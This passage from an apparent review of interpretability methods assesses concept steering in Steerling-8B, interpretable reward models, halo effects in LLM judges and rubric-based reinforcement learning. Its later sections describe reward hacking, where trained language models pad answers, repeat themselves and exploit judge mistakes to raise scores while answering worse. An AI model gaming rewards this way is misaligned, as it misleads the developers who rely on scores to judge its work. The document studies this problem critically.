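- The match between a concept's name and the tokens its vector favours was not a training target at first. The later steering phases did reward typical words, although the score hardly changed.

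Guide Labs reports a more independent figure, an AUC of 96.2% for the model's detection of supervised concepts in new text. Given one text with a concept and one without, the concept's activation is higher for the text that has it about 96% of the time. The test shows that activations contain the labelled information, but not whether they contain anything else. Ismail and colleagues came closer to a leakage test by training probes on the concept part and the leftover part of the hidden state. The probes detected concepts better from the concept part. This checks whether information about named concepts is also in the leftover part, but not whether the named concepts contain other information.

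Madsen and colleagues report no direct test of leakage within a named concept. Park's shuffled-label test could be adapted by retraining a small version of Steerling with each chunk's labels taken from another chunk. If the concepts' share of the score stayed near 88%, that share would not be evidence of whether the names are right. A test that needs less compute would change only the athlete's gender in a sports article and measure how far the "sports" activation moved.

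### An attempt to correct clinical errors

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested in March whether changing concept values could correct mistakes that matter. They gave Steerling 400 short medical cases and asked whether each needed action. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real, de-identified messages about patients. Three physicians had judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous drug combination.

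Steerling detected 51 of the 144. Basu and colleagues tested the edits on the physician-written hazards, of which Steerling had caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, they used the other cases to select the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed hazards. They then set those concepts to various fixed values and ran the model again.

They also tried three methods on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which had caught 65 of the 144 hazards. One used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into separate features, and fixed the features linked to hazards at high values. The other two, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", pushed the model's internal state in the direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones. They differed mainly in the layer where they did this.

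| Method | Model | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to high but realistic values | Steerling | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strongest setting | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
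| Separator vector, strongest setting | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Editing the hazard concepts did more harm than good and worked no better than editing random ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that being able to read a model's internal values does not mean being able to correct its errors, and they warn regulators not to assume that it does.

The warning is sensible, but the Steerling results are weak support for it because the model performed close to chance. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. The version available at the time had not been trained to follow instructions.

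Chance may also explain most of the changes. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random. Basu and colleagues turned this randomness off when steering with the two direction-based methods but do not mention doing so for Steerling. If each new run gave every hazard a 36% chance of detection, the model's original rate on these cases, about 30 of the 85 missed hazards would be detected and about 30 of the 47 detected hazards would be missed. After the edits to random concepts, the actual numbers were 26 and 29. Rerunning the unedited model with different random choices would have shown how much effect the edits had, but the study did not include this.

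Basu and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the edits to inactive concepts, since 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But Steerling is designed to have only a few concepts active at a time. The remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts per case, close to the 32 that the model uses at each position. A more telling result is that the selected named concepts had nearly the same average activation for caught hazards (0.053) as for missed ones (0.051), so changing them was unlikely to fix much. The relevant information may have been in the discovered concepts, which the study did not change.

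The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. Basu and colleagues calculated the direction for the separator vector from the same hazards they tested it on, which probably inflates its result. They did not run a matching test of a random direction at the strongest setting.

The study emphasises that a probe of Qwen's internal activations could tell hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98%, although the model's answers caught only 45% of the hazards. The two figures measure different things, and the probe's task was easier than it seems. The physician wrote 92% of the hazardous cases but only 27% of the harmless ones, so a probe that only recognised the physician's writing would reach an AUC of about 83%. Part of the gap also arises because the study checked the answers by searching for set phrases such as "call your doctor". A broader list of phrases raised Qwen's detection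 rate from 45% to 73%.

A formula, rather than a person, chose the concepts and their new values, so the study also did not test interventions in the usual sense. Madsen and colleagues have since trained a version of Steerling to follow instructions, so a fairer test is now possible. Clinicians could correct the concepts they consider wrong, and researchers could compare the results with repeated runs of the unedited model.

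## Reward models that score answers through named qualities

Steerling-8B's named concepts are inside the model that writes the text. Other developers put named qualities into a reward model, a separate model that scores a language model's answers during training.

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers usually collect comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The standard formula is

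P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the scores and σ turns their difference into a probability. A lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A single score doesn't show which qualities of an answer produced it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a score that comes 40% from an answer's helpfulness and 60% from its length. Someone who could see this split would notice the bias towards long answers and could base the score on helpfulness alone.

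Qualities can also conflict. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked what Real Madrid's president thinks of Ronaldo's contract. The part of the model trained for helpfulness speculated about Ronaldo's future, while the part trained for honesty kept to the information in the source. A single score doesn't show how a reward model weighs helpfulness against honesty.

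### ArmoRM and the concept bottleneck reward model

Wang and colleagues' model, ArmoRM, scores each answer on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network uses the prompt to set the weight of each quality, so that safety can count more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The ordinary reward model it was built from scored 83.6, and a model about 40 times as large scored 89.3.

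Most of the quality scores rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that brought its correlation with verbosity to zero on UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers with scores from GPT-4. This removes the average trend on those answers. As with concept whitening in image classifiers, zero correlation does not rule out other kinds of dependence.

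Overall preference can also influence the named scores in a less visible way. Wang and colleagues took a network that had already learned to predict overall preferences, froze it, and computed a score for each quality from its internal values. An "honesty" score may therefore partly reflect how much people would like the answer overall.

A year later, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the concept bottleneck design to rewards. Their model predicts ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and readability, and computes

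r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀,

where each c is a concept score and the weights w depend on the prompt. The model gives a mean and a variance for each concept score, so it can express uncertainty. It learns concepts and preferences jointly, with equal weight on both, which lets preference errors alter the concept scores as in jointly trained image classifiers.

Labelling ten concepts for every pair of answers is expensive, so the researchers looked for the labels most worth buying. Their best rule uses expected information gain,

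gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p),

where p is the model's probability that the first answer is better on a given concept, H is uncertainty in bits, and the averages run over plausible versions of the model. (The paper has the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.) Suppose two versions give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the first answer is more honest. The average is 0.5, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, but each version alone has only 0.47 bits, so the label should be worth 0.53 bits. If both versions say 0.5, the gain is zero. The model is just as unsure, but its versions agree that the comparison is a toss-up, so the label would not help to choose between them.

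Laguna and colleagues compared four rules for choosing which labels to acquire on UltraFeedback, using five random starts and acquiring 320 labels at a time. Expected information gain improved concept accuracy faster than random selection or the two other rules, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. They present these results as curves, without stating the accuracies.

Laguna and colleagues describe the resulting models as more interpretable, but they measured concept accuracy, which is how often the model agreed with its labels about which answer was better on each concept. The two-coin model had perfect concept accuracy even though its explanation was completely misleading. Laguna and colleagues mention that concept bottlenecks can leak and cite a way to measure leakage, but they do not report measuring it in their own model. They also did not ask people to predict or correct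 the model's decisions.

### One judge for the qualities and the preference

The labels raise a more basic problem because they came from another language model, GPT-4o, which compared pairs of answers on each of the ten concepts. Laguna and colleagues then used a weighted sum of those ratings to determine which answer was "preferred". The concept set is therefore complete by construction, as it was for the Dutch liveability index, so high preference accuracy would not show that the ten concepts explain what people prefer.

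For the original labels in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scored about 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave each answer an overall score in a separate request. Developers derive preferences either from the overall score or from the average of the four qualities, so GPT-4 supplies both the preferences and the quality scores used to explain them.

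Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of three people on 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with each person about 60% of the time, slightly more than the people agreed with one another. This supports using GPT-4 to judge which answer is better overall, but the comparison did not cover the separate qualities.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) report in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that truthfulness and instruction-following scores in UltraFeedback have a correlation of 0.63. Some of this correlation must be real, since a capable model tends to write answers that are good in several ways. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) builds a reward model on the assumption that quality scores and overall preference rise together. But part of the correlation may come from the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression colours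 their ratings of separate qualities.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) gave early evidence of a halo effect in language models. When GPT-4 rated several qualities of a summary together, its scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) suggests that newer judges do better. It tested 12 of them on two sets of essays, using a measure that allows for real differences in ability. On one set, the median halo was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. No model had a stronger halo than the worse human rater on either set. Replacing the model judge with people would therefore not remove the halo effect.

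A halo has an awkward consequence for weighted scores. Suppose each score sᵢ is the true quality qᵢ plus the same general liking h. If the weights add up to one, the reward is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + h.

The liking, or halo, passes through in full whatever the weights are. Even if a user puts all the weight on honesty, the resulting score reflects both honesty and liking. Averaging the scores increases the share due to liking, because differences between the true qualities partly cancel while the liking does not. In the worst case, where the true qualities are unrelated and liking alone produces a correlation of 0.63 between every pair of scores, liking accounts for 63% of the variation in each score but 87% of the variation in the average of four.

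The extra information is already in the labels, so most leakage tests would miss it, as they would with the species-wide bird labels. Asking about one quality at a time may help, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements for this reason.

Correlated qualities in the training data also make a reward model less reliable on answers where the correlation differs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined an artificial preference as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained ordinary reward models on the resulting choices. When the two qualities had a correlation of about 0.6 in training, accuracy was 67.8% on answers similar to the training data and 59.7% on answers where the correlation was negative. When they were uncorrelated in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. If the training data contain few truthful answers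 that ignore the instructions, a reward model has little basis for telling the two qualities apart.

### A clear explanation for the wrong choice

Suppose a reward model weights helpfulness at 0.5, honesty at 0.3 and clarity at 0.2, and its "helpfulness" score rises by one point for every 100 words, regardless of their content. Answer A has 100 words, and answer B has 500, many of them padding.

| Quality | Weight | A, true value | A, model's score | B, true value | B, model's score |
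|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 7.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Answer A is better on every quality, but the model scores B higher. Its explanation gives B 1.0 more for helpfulness, 0.6 less for honesty and 0.2 less for clarity, a net lead of 0.2. The arithmetic is exact and the reasons sound sensible, but the explanation leaves out length.

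Moving weight from helpfulness to honesty would reverse this choice, but real helpfulness would then also count for less. To find the fault, someone would have to pad an answer and see whether its helpfulness score rises.

### Training a language model to raise the scores

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model, which gets more reward for whatever raises them. The earlier examples had no such incentive, since a river's flow does not depend on a model's soil-moisture store, and nothing in the online climate runs rewarded a network for producing errors of a particular kind, even though its errors changed its next inputs. In the reward-model example above, another 100 words of padding raise the reward by 0.5, while making the answer one point more honest raises it by 0.3. A small fault in what the "helpfulness" score measures can therefore become a regular pattern in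 the language model's answers. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising the measured reward at the expense of what it was meant to measure.

Length is a realistic example. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which most of the reward gained in training for helpfulness came from longer answers.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained language models for helpfulness and one other quality at a time, then scored their answers with ArmoRM. With human labels from the HelpSteer dataset, correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weighting they tried. With UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, the scores for honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following all fell. This was unexpected because, before training, these scores correlated with helpfulness at 0.81 to 0.88, and the labels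 favoured different answers in only 16 to 19% of pairs.

The models trained on UltraFeedback began writing very long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with repetition blocked, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, whereas training on HelpSteer had raised correctness by at most about 0.07. The "truthfulness" score may therefore partly measure fluency. The researchers caution that the new answers also differed in content, so they may actually have been more truthful. The experiments on the two datasets also used different base models, so the source of the labels is not the only possible cause of the differences between their results.

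### Checklists as rewards

Many developers now use rubrics, which are checklists of specific criteria for each prompt. For example, a medical rubric might include the criterion that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. These criteria are much more specific than "helpfulness", so people can check individual verdicts.

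Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how training exploits a judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

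Problems remained even with a better judge. Using the rubrics, the three strong models preferred the medically trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

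*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up scores across criteria, which lets an answer that misses the crucial advice make up the points by meeting easy, less important criteria. After training on medical rubrics, a model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training.

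| Reward used in medical training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with the length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria helped and shortening the answers hardly did, which supports the paper's explanation. But ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points. It still adds the group scores together, and its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics omit important faults, may account for some of the remaining loss. A model trained only to imitate example answers from the same collection reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with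 about the same coverage as ProRubric, although it did worse on medical and science exams. This suggests that the damage came from training the model to raise the scores, not from the medical examples.

A language model also applied the physicians' criteria, so these figures are not clinicians' own judgments. Judges without a rubric are not always reliable either. When comparing science answers, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and another in 90%.

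Rubrics did help with writing. Appropriateness rose by 16 points even with the ordinary weighted sum, and both judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why, but it reports that merely naming a checklist item barely raised the score under the writing rubrics, whereas it raised the score substantially in medicine.

Other researchers try to make the checklist harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

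### Factors that get their names afterwards

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, let the reward model find its own factors. The reward is

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …,

where θ is how strongly a factor is present in an answer and Φ is the factor's weight across all answers. Neither can be negative, so one factor cannot cancel another within an answer's score. Training also pushes most of them towards zero, which is meant to remove factors that reflect accidental patterns. The model learns from preferences alone, without labels for any quality.

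Duan and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs. This is a large improvement, but some bias probably remains, since a perfect model would tend to score the longer answers in these pairs lower.

The benefits for a language model trained with these rewards are less clear. Duan and colleagues report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 points for one model and 6.6 for another. Averaging their scores for the individual benchmarks gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and more than half of the 7.5 comes from a single trivia test. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model and the same model without this training. They preferred the trained model's answers 51% of the time and called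 it a tie 18% of the time. That comparison does not show whether training with an ordinary reward model would have worked as well.

The factors have numbers instead of names, and GPT-5 wrote descriptions of the most important ones after training. Like Steerling's discovered concepts, the factors need not match anything an expert would have chosen. A developer can find out how much honesty counted towards a score only if one of the factors happens to represent honesty.
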